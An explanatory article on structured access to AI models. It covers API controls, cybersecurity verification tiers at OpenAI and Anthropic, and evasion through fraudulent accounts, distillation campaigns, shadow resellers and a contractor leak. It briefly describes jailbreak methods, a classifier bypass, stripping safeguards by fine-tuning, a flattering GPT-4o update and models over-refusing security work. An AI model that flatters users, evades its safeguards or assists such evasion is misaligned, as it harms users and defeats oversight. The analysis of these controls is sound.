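# Structured access: API-level access controls as a safeguard for AI models

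## What is structured access, and why does it keep the model on the provider's servers?

Structured access means letting people use an AI model through a service its developer runs, under rules about who may do what with it, without giving them the model itself. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022), a book chapter from the University of Oxford, named the approach and set out the reasons for it. The main alternative is to publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A model is called open-weight if anyone can download and run its weights.

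Developers have options between secrecy and full publication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists seven levels of access. At the most closed level, nobody outside the company can interact with the model. At the next level, people can use the model only through one application, such as a phone chatbot. Other models are available through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's servers. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. At the other three levels, the developer releases the model's weights, with varying amounts of code and data and varying license terms. Structured access covers the hosted applications and the APIs.

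Providers use several kinds of safeguard for a hosted model. Refusal training makes the model decline harmful requests. A classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks or flags harmful ones. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses one classifier for inputs and another that filters the answer as the model generates it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should stop, for instance by writing a harmful question in Morse code or splitting it into innocent-looking parts across separate conversations.

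Refusals and classifiers rely mainly on the content of a conversation, but a dual-use request may be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. An official responsible for repairing a country's defenses against biological attack and someone planning an attack could ask the same question about weak points in those defenses. Access controls give the provider information about the customer. A know-your-customer (KYC) check verifies a customer's identity, and sometimes their work, before service begins. Banks developed the practice, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed extending it to companies that supply the computing power for training AI models. A verified access program gives vetted users capabilities, or reduced refusals, that ordinary users do not get. Some programs have several tiers, each with its own entry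 requirements and permissions.

A rate limit is a cruder control that caps how many requests an account may send in a given time. OpenAI lists protection against misuse as one purpose of its limits, but its example is someone flooding the API with requests to overload it. The limits also apply to a customer's whole organization or project, not each user. Providers now combine these measures. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes trained refusals, classifiers and after-the-fact detection around one model, with a restricted program for the model's most advanced cybersecurity uses.

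### The model as a file and as a tool

When Shevlane wrote, AI researchers were debating "publication norms", or which models, code and methods a laboratory should publish. He thought this debate was too narrow because it treated a model only as information.

A trained model is a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on. They can also run it on a suitable computer to do practical work, such as writing the conclusion of an essay or sorting social media posts by political category. Publishing the file gives others both the information in it and the tool. If the developer instead keeps the file and answers requests, others can only use the tool. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that lets its holder into certain rooms of a building. He also points to laboratories that print DNA to order. Their customers can do useful research with the DNA, but somebody could use the same service to make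 a bioweapon, so the laboratories have to screen orders.

These services must run the model on hardware the users do not possess, and most use the cloud. Shevlane gives the unusual but helpful example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In 2020 DeepMind kept the model to itself and gave biologists its predictions for proteins of the COVID-19 virus, without building them an interface.

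The separation is not quite complete. Anyone who uses a model learns that its capabilities are achievable and learns something about the form of its inputs. A more determined user can train another model on its answers, a technique called distillation.

### Why publishing only part of a model falls short

Shevlane argues that developers are unlikely to get the same protection by publishing most of a model and withholding the dangerous part, because selective disclosure works badly for "how to" information, such as a weapon blueprint or software code. It works well for facts, so a hospital can share some of a patient's data and keep the rest private. But a single piece of know-how has many applications, some good and some bad. He finds no "sweet spot" where users know enough for the good applications but not for the bad ones, and users who know too little cannot use the technology at all.

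His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot model that Microsoft researchers trained on 147 million conversation-like exchanges from Reddit. In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) published the model but withheld the decoder, the code that generates text from it, citing "occasional toxic outputs". Without a decoder, the model produces only numerical weights for pieces of text, not sentences. A substitute decoder restores its full function, including the toxic outputs. Substitutes were easy to find, since the project's own web page, Microsoft's *DialoGPT* (2019), linked to several, including one that was ten lines long.

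Shevlane allows that people determined enough to find a decoder may be more responsible on average, but this one was a ten-line script linked from the project page, so having to find it can't have screened out many people. The release did serve one of the researchers' main aims, which was to let others study offensive output. Zhang and colleagues also ran an invitation-only demonstration site with toxicity controls, which was much closer to structured access than the release.

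Even if a developer could pick exactly the right information to share, recipients could pass it on, including to people the developer would have turned away. Nobody could take the information back, either. This matters because a technology's effects are hard to predict, and they change as other technologies and potential misusers appear.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted itself. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. It could not have replaced all those copies with an earlier version. Hosting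 sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies of a model, which is a real barrier to casual misusers according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but motivated people can still get copies that others have saved or posted elsewhere.

OpenAI had tried selective disclosure on a larger scale with GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters. *Better language models and their implications* announced the model in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk, and published a version with 124 million parameters instead. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI called this a staged release, and gave selected research partners the larger versions early.

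Shevlane does not count GPT-2's release as structured access. Model size is an imprecise control because the smaller versions were worse at nearly everything, not just at writing fake news. People could also freely modify the versions they downloaded. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, for example, fine-tuned GPT-2 models to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

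Still, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse when it published the full model. GPT-2 therefore illustrates a lack of controls, but not harm that controls would have prevented. By August 2019, OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Structured access would not have covered those replicas either, because a developer can enforce its rules only on the copies it holds.

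### Use controls and the controls that protect them

Shevlane divides the controls used in structured access into two kinds. Use controls govern who may use a system, for what, and with which capabilities. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the system, or building their own version of it, to escape the use controls.

Use controls can be built into the software or into the procedure for getting access. To prevent a language model from being used for medical diagnosis, a developer could remove medical text from the training data so that the model never learns the subject. This is a software-level control. The developer could instead use a procedural control, asking customers how they plan to use the model and turning away those who want diagnoses, which leaves its medical knowledge available to everyone else. Google's Cloud Vision service used both kinds of control.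 Its facial recognition worked only on a set of celebrities, and Google limited which customers could use it.

Neither kind works well once the model is public. A user can retrain the model until it has the missing capability. If the developer has also published the training code, the user can rerun training on different data or edit the loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) so that it no longer penalizes unsafe behavior. Vetting fails because anyone with a copy can share it with people who were never vetted.

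When Shevlane wrote, this was largely reasoning about what users could do, and users have since done it. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have versions fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards, and that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Users can also trivially switch off filters that developers ship alongside a model.

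Some software-level controls last longer than others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful material from the training data is ten times more effective at preventing harmful fine-tuning than defenses added after training, though it may also remove some beneficial capabilities. But Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim for an open-weight model is therefore to make undoing them burdensome.

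Shevlane also considered ways to protect models that run on users' own machines. One method distills the model into a smaller and simpler one that is harder to fine-tune. Another adds weights that don't affect performance unless someone alters them, in which case the model stops working properly. A third encrypts the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key. He calls this effort "an uphill struggle", necessary mainly where a constant internet connection isn't feasible, as in self-driving cars. None of these methods lets the developer see how people use the model.

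### What a hosted service makes possible

GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, is Shevlane's early example of structured access proper. OpenAI opened an API to it in June 2020 as a private beta and kept the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons, only the last of which concerned misuse. The API would bring in revenue, and the models were too large and expensive for most customers to run. OpenAI also could not predict how people would use the models and wanted to be able to adjust access if some uses turned out to be harmful.

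OpenAI approved customers and use cases, and every proposed application had to pass a production review before it reached the public. Reviewers asked how risky the application was, who its end users were, how the customer planned to deal with misuse, and how open-ended it was. Open-endedness mattered because an application that turns any prompt into large amounts of text is especially easy to misuse.

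According to Shevlane, OpenAI generally allowed extracting keywords from a passage, prohibited spam, and judged social media posts case by case. OpenAI did not want chatbots that would talk about anything, but it would probably have approved one that answered only mathematics questions. A customer could build the mathematics chatbot by placing a few sample exchanges before each user's question, including one in which the chatbot declines a question about the 1996 US presidential election because it is not about mathematics. The model might then continue the pattern.

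Because each request passes through the provider's servers, the provider can also check whether customers keep their promises. For example, it could notice that the mathematics chatbot had begun answering questions on any subject, and close the account. It can set quotas, which Shevlane values partly because they make it harder to copy a model through its outputs. He also proposes different tiers of access for different kinds of user.

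A provider can also change the rules after launch. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a short summary of his chapter, Shevlane connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are apparent, it is too late to reverse them. A provider that discovers serious harm can limit what a hosted model does or withdraw it.

Structured access can also let customers modify a model under supervision. A customer submits training data, the provider vets the proposed change on safety and ethical grounds and runs the training, and the customer uses the result without holding the weights. This restores some of the flexibility of open software, but Casper and colleagues note that several research teams have weakened models' safeguards through such fine-tuning services, so the protection depends on how well the provider vets changes.

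These safeguards depend on the weights staying on the provider's servers. A thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen model as easily as from a published one, and would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain a company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no known case of confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but cites research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

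Shevlane bases his case for hosting on what it allows a provider to do, and does not measure how much misuse the GPT-3 rules prevented. He acknowledges the objection that structured access centralizes power with developers, and answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules.

Besides preventing misuse, Shevlane wanted structured access to let outside researchers study a model's internal workings without receiving its weights, both for safety research and to hold developers to account. A researcher might send the developer an analysis program and get back only the results, or use a special login with deeper access than commercial customers have. Developers might also give researchers access to checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model from earlier in its training. He leaves open how much of a model's interior a developer can expose before an outsider could rebuild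 it. To prevent misuse, developers also have to decide which customers should get which capabilities.

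## How do providers decide who gets which capabilities?

Some of the most detailed rules are in cybersecurity, where OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both run verified access programs. Many cybersecurity requests are dual-use, so Anthropic's public models block most of this work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Such blocks also hinder legitimate security work. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described many defenders running into high refusal rates across the leading models. Both companies now lift some of the blocks for people they have vetted.

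### Applying for OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched its program as Trusted Access for Cyber and now runs it as part of Daybreak, its suite of security products. Since August 2026 the program has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defensive work, such as analyzing malware, responding to break-ins and checking that patches work. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research.

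An independent researcher who wants Blue access must be at least 18, live in a region where OpenAI offers the program, and pay for an eligible plan. The researcher must also secure their account with a hardware key, a small physical device that holds a passkey nobody can copy off it. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count. During registration, the key sends signed information about the key's model, which OpenAI uses to check that the key qualifies. The researcher can start the identity check only after registering a qualifying key.

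OpenAI uses the identity check to confirm who is applying, while the key makes it harder for someone else to take over the account later. OpenAI planned to require keys from September 1, then gave existing users until October 1. Users who remove their only qualifying key can lose their approval and have to verify their identity again. After finding a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to reapply.

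A company applies once, through an administrator, and may have to describe its security team and the work it plans to do. OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A paid contract does not guarantee approval. Only organizations can apply for Red, although some individuals may have access as an exception.

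The tier determines which models have reduced safeguards. In this table, "standard" means the safeguards every customer gets, and "reduced" means the model refuses fewer cybersecurity requests.

| Model | Without Daybreak | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard | Standard, unless the organization also has Red | Reduced |
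| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard | Standard | Reduced |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, with separate approval |

Blue mostly relaxes the screening that OpenAI puts around a general-purpose model but leaves the model's own refusal training in place. Red adds specialist models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0% with Red. One request was for a tool that gets around the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies. Sol refused it with and without Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber complied.

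The test behind the 2.0% figure consisted of the kind of work OpenAI reserves for Red, so the figure doesn't mean that Blue is useless. The test also measured models' willingness to do the work more than their skill at it. On another internal test, which scored models on finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, GPT-5.6 Cyber did worse than Sol. OpenAI thinks this is because GPT-5.6 Cyber sometimes writes shorter, less detailed reports.

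An organization with Red access needs separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI must verify the organization's security setup. API requests to the model must come from a network address on an allowlist, so someone who stole the organization's API key couldn't simply use it from another network.

After approval, an administrator still has to enable the reduced refusals for particular employees or API projects. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then have to turn on a Daybreak toggle, which is off by default. Software that calls the newer models through the API has to specify Daybreak in the request. These steps should help a company keep permissions meant for its security team out of, say, its customer service chatbot. OpenAI also forbids customers to resell their access or build it into products for outside users.

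### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it initially limited access to a short list of organizations. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not want to release a model with these abilities to the public before it had better safeguards. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

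Some people used Mythos Preview without authorization, but Anthropic kept adding partners. In June it announced about 150 more organizations in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop. Its separate Cyber Verification Program reduced safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams.

On June 9 Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5, the public version, used classifiers to detect distillation attempts and requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic told users when this happened and reported that it affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5 had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and at first only Glasswing partners could use it.

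With this arrangement, Anthropic doesn't have to train a separate, weaker model for the public. When it vets a customer, it is deciding which safeguards to remove. Much of the difference between what the public and vetted users can do therefore depends on the classifiers working.

On October 6 Anthropic combined Glasswing and the older verification program into a new Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. Every tier includes the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The tier determines which kinds of work the safeguards allow, whereas in Daybreak a higher tier unlocks more models.

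Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis, and finding and confirming vulnerabilities. Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and individual researchers can all apply. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations provide their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

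Red Team Access adds exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a flaw) and authorized penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Only organizations can apply, and each can request access for up to 75 users. A testing firm can qualify with an industry accreditation or recent credit for discovering a publicly cataloged vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent test report, contract or client reference. Every applicant must attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. Anthropic partly relies on the applicant's word for this, but it enforces some requirements itself. For example, a workspace in its API console stays inactive until the administrator turns off API keys, because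 anyone who obtained a key could use it.

Specialized Access, the tier with the fewest restrictions, is for up to 25 people per organization who test systems such as power grids, flight systems and the networks that transfer money between banks. Applicants, even those that run a power grid, have to show that they are authorized to attack such systems in tests and explain which work they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every new application with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review for current models.

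Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Anthropic may also turn away an organization whose identity or work it can't confirm. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* adds that the company is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or repurpose them. The company also considers whether anyone could legally compel an organization to share its access.

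Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true total to be much higher. It is good evidence that vetted users put the models to defensive use, but it doesn't measure how much misuse the vetting prevented.

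Anthropic has a smaller program for the life sciences. When it launched Fable 5, it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of questions about bioweapons was enough, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had done well at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This ability is useful for gene therapy, which uses viruses to deliver genes, but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards on the model for a small number of researchers but keep the cybersecurity safeguards. Liu calls the later scheme the Life Sciences Verification Program in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. Approval for cybersecurity work does not lift the biology safeguards.

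### Data retention and monitoring

Vetted users also give up some privacy. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on models at that level, including the public version. It says it will not train models on this data and will log every time an employee looks at it. The retention is meant to help catch new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, which a classifier checking each request separately might miss.

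The Cyber Verification Program requires data retention and, by default, human review of requests flagged by automated systems. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support this review, so Anthropic offers the program there only to organizations exempt from data retention. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would let eligible customers keep the retained data in cloud storage they control.

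OpenAI handles data retention separately, so joining Daybreak does not change a customer's existing data settings. Customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain must set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that flagged activity can lead to a review of other conversations on the same account, within the limits of its retention policies. Such a review can help distinguish a persistent attacker from a security professional who asks about similar techniques.

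### Who should decide?

These programs give two companies a lot of power over who can use some of the best tools in cybersecurity. Shevlane suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He also argued that wide use of a technology is not the same as shared control over it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, many more people can use the model, but each decides alone what to do with it, and someone harmed by one of those users has no more say in how the model is used than before.

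On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government placed both models under export controls. Anthropic had to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

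The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had gotten the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same. Every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also reports that government researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests.

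The restrictions ended in stages. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 on June 26. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic committed to giving officials early access to test its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notifying them quickly about significant jailbreaks. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back the licensing requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

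At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI says it told the government who the partners were, while The Next Web (2026) reports that officials individually approved about 20 of them. OpenAI began a public release on July 9 with the administration's approval, according to Quartz (2026).

These events support Shevlane's claim that an outside authority can control access to a hosted model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from everyone and restored it less than three weeks later. But no settled public rules governed the process. Anthropic noted that governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak should lead them to act, and called for a durable and transparent process. OpenAI said government control of access should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and defenders. The public also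 gained little control, because officials and Anthropic settled the matter in daily private talks.

The companies' choices also affect competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depend on access to models. Glasswing gives this argument some support, since CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were among its first partners and got Mythos Preview months before Anthropic opened applications to the wider industry. Anthropic also competes in this market. In August it made Mythos 5 available in its own product, Claude Security, while its partners' tools did not yet have it, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

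The October program is more open, with published criteria and a route for small testing firms. But a firm that wants to serve clients with its access needs a second approval for each service or product, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. At OpenAI, support staff cannot overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed.

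## How do people get around access controls?

A provider can check who opened an account, but it can't see who is sending the requests. People have used this gap to reach hosted models through false accounts, resellers and, in the case of Claude Mythos Preview, a supplier's systems.

### False accounts

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) reports that three Chinese AI laboratories used Claude anyway to train their own models. They had more than 16 million exchanges with it, each a prompt and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

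A single prompt from these campaigns could look harmless. Anthropic's example is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. This becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The DeepSeek accounts also shared payment methods and sent their traffic in synchronized patterns. Anthropic traced these accounts to particular researchers at the lab using request metadata, the technical information sent with each request. Metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and saw the lab redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

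Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it has a commercial interest in the subject. It also used the report to argue for export controls on chips. But OpenAI made a similar accusation the same month, in a memo to a House committee that accused DeepSeek of free-riding on American labs, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named all three labs, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, in a joint advisory on distillation.

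Rate limits are weak against this kind of campaign because a lab can divide the work among many accounts. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each. If a provider capped every account at, say, 100 exchanges a day, one account would need about 438 years to make 16 million exchanges, but 24,000 accounts would need about a week. If the provider halved the cap, the lab could keep its pace by doubling its accounts, so the strength of a per-account limit depends on how much another account costs.

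Labs seem to have gotten around access controls at low cost. They usually go through proxy services. These services open accounts in bulk with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, or use API keys stolen from real customers. When Anthropic bans one account, the service replaces it with a new one. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

The campaigns grew after the February report. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reports that, in a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of making 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, so most of these accounts could have stayed well under a daily cap of 100. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) attributes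 more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. At the peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from just over 3,500 accounts, or about 860 each. A cap of 100 would have restricted these accounts, but Alibaba could have kept the same pace with about 30,000 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

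By September, Anthropic had found further campaigns by seven Chinese labs, all against models on general release. It had not observed any attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. This is some evidence that vetting helps against mass extraction, since a stolen payment card isn't enough to get into a vetted program. But the labs may have had little reason to try while the public models still gave them useful training data, and Anthropic may have missed some attempts.

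### Resale

Proxy services also sell to ordinary customers. A shadow API is an unofficial service that resells purported access to a provider's model. The provider sees the reseller's account, so it learns nothing about the buyer by checking the account holder's identity or location.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for shadow APIs in the code behind academic papers. They started with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. They found 92 projects that called language models through APIs, and 21 of these used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for those services' addresses to find more projects and services, and repeated this until no new services turned up. They ended with 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences and journals. Most of these papers' authors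 worked at institutions in places such as China, where providers restrict access.

This is good evidence that people want a way around regional limits, though some also use resellers to save money or avoid payment problems. One service charged about seven times the official rate for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, so low prices can't be the only reason people use resellers. The 187 papers don't measure the size of the market, because they include only users whom the researchers could trace through published code. They are also weak evidence about criminal use, since criminals are unlikely to publish their code.

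Buyers don't always get the model they pay for. Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models on each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints (the addresses to which software sends its requests). They fingerprinted each model by comparing its answers to a set of chosen questions with those of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the answers best matched a different model from the one advertised. One service charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

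The researchers also tested the method on endpoints they had built, where they knew which model was answering. It wrongly flagged 3% of the cases without a substitution and missed 5% of the substitutions. At that false-alarm rate, only about one of the 11 failures would be a false alarm.

These resellers apparently got most requests past the regional limits, though not always to the right model. Of the 18 endpoints sold as GPT or Gemini models, 15 matched some model from the right company. In four of the failures, the buyer seems to have received a different model from the same American company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Four other failures involved models from DeepSeek, which is itself Chinese. The failures therefore don't show that regional limits stopped nearly half of the buyers.

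Passing the fingerprint check doesn't guarantee the full service, either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed, but they scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have reduced how much the model reasons before answering, to save money. Their tests covered only three of the 17 services and none of Anthropic's models.

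Resale also lets labs distill a model without opening any accounts. Some proxy services save their customers' conversations and sell them. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime trained on transcripts it had bought from such vendors, and MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. Moonshot secretly passed requests from its own customers to Claude, then presented Claude's answers as coming from its Kimi models. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day, which is too few for any practical rate limit to catch. The customers had no way of knowing that their data, some of it sensitive, was going to Anthropic. One apparent customer, whom Anthropic thinks was affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person.

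### A contractor's access to Mythos Preview

People use false accounts and resale mostly to get around controls on public models. Anthropic chose which organizations could use Mythos Preview, but a small group outside them gained access on April 7, the day the company announced the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the access two weeks later, citing a person familiar with the matter and documentation its reporters had seen. The group belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord, where members gathered information about unreleased AI models. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

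One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group reportedly combined this person's access with a guess at the model's web address. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the guess drew on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. So weaknesses at two outside companies may have contributed to the leak.

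Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor's environment. Its statements support the basic story but not every detail of how the group got in.

The group had reportedly used Mythos Preview regularly since April 7 and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. It did not use the model for cyberattacks. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* notes that the group's members were "building simple websites". One member claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models, but Anthropic did not confirm this.

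The incident shows that an unvetted group could use a restricted model for two weeks, but it isn't evidence of serious harm. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner organizations probably had access. This is a fair point about the size of the program. He also inferred that China must already have breached the model, but one group getting in through a contractor doesn't show that a government did.

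### Which countermeasures address which failure?

To deal with false accounts, a provider can try to work out which ones belong together. Anthropic now looks for signs of proxy networks and tries to attribute the activity to an organization, so that it can act against all of the organization's accounts at once. A provider could also set one limit for the whole group, so that opening another account would not add to the group's allowance. But these measures work only on the accounts the provider manages to link, and Alibaba had a second pool of accounts ready when it lost the first.

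Providers can also make new accounts harder to get. After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes fraudsters exploited most. It can now demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

Stricter enforcement will block some legitimate customers. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for violations of all kinds. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number of appeals. That percentage doesn't measure the error rate for all bans, because people with fraudulent accounts have less reason to appeal, and some people banned by mistake may not bother to appeal.

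Another approach is to make each account less useful to a distiller. Claude's reasoning is especially valuable as training data, so Anthropic shows users only a summary of it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives results from the company's tests. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Summaries therefore reduce what a distiller gains, but a distiller can still learn a lot from them.

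Anthropic has also restricted ways of tricking Claude into revealing its full reasoning. At first, some of these restrictions applied only to new API accounts, which made older accounts more useful to anyone who could steal or rent one. According to Anthropic, the restrictions apply to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning now get tighter usage limits, and Anthropic charges for many of the requests it blocks.

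Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that the new methods have reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the measure as "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", where tokens are the pieces of text a model processes. This measure doesn't count the ordinary answers that distillers can still collect, and it depends on Anthropic recognizing distillers. Still, a reduction of this size would be much larger than any shown for rate limits alone. The defenses also cost Anthropic what it called meaningful revenue, since distillers are paying customers.

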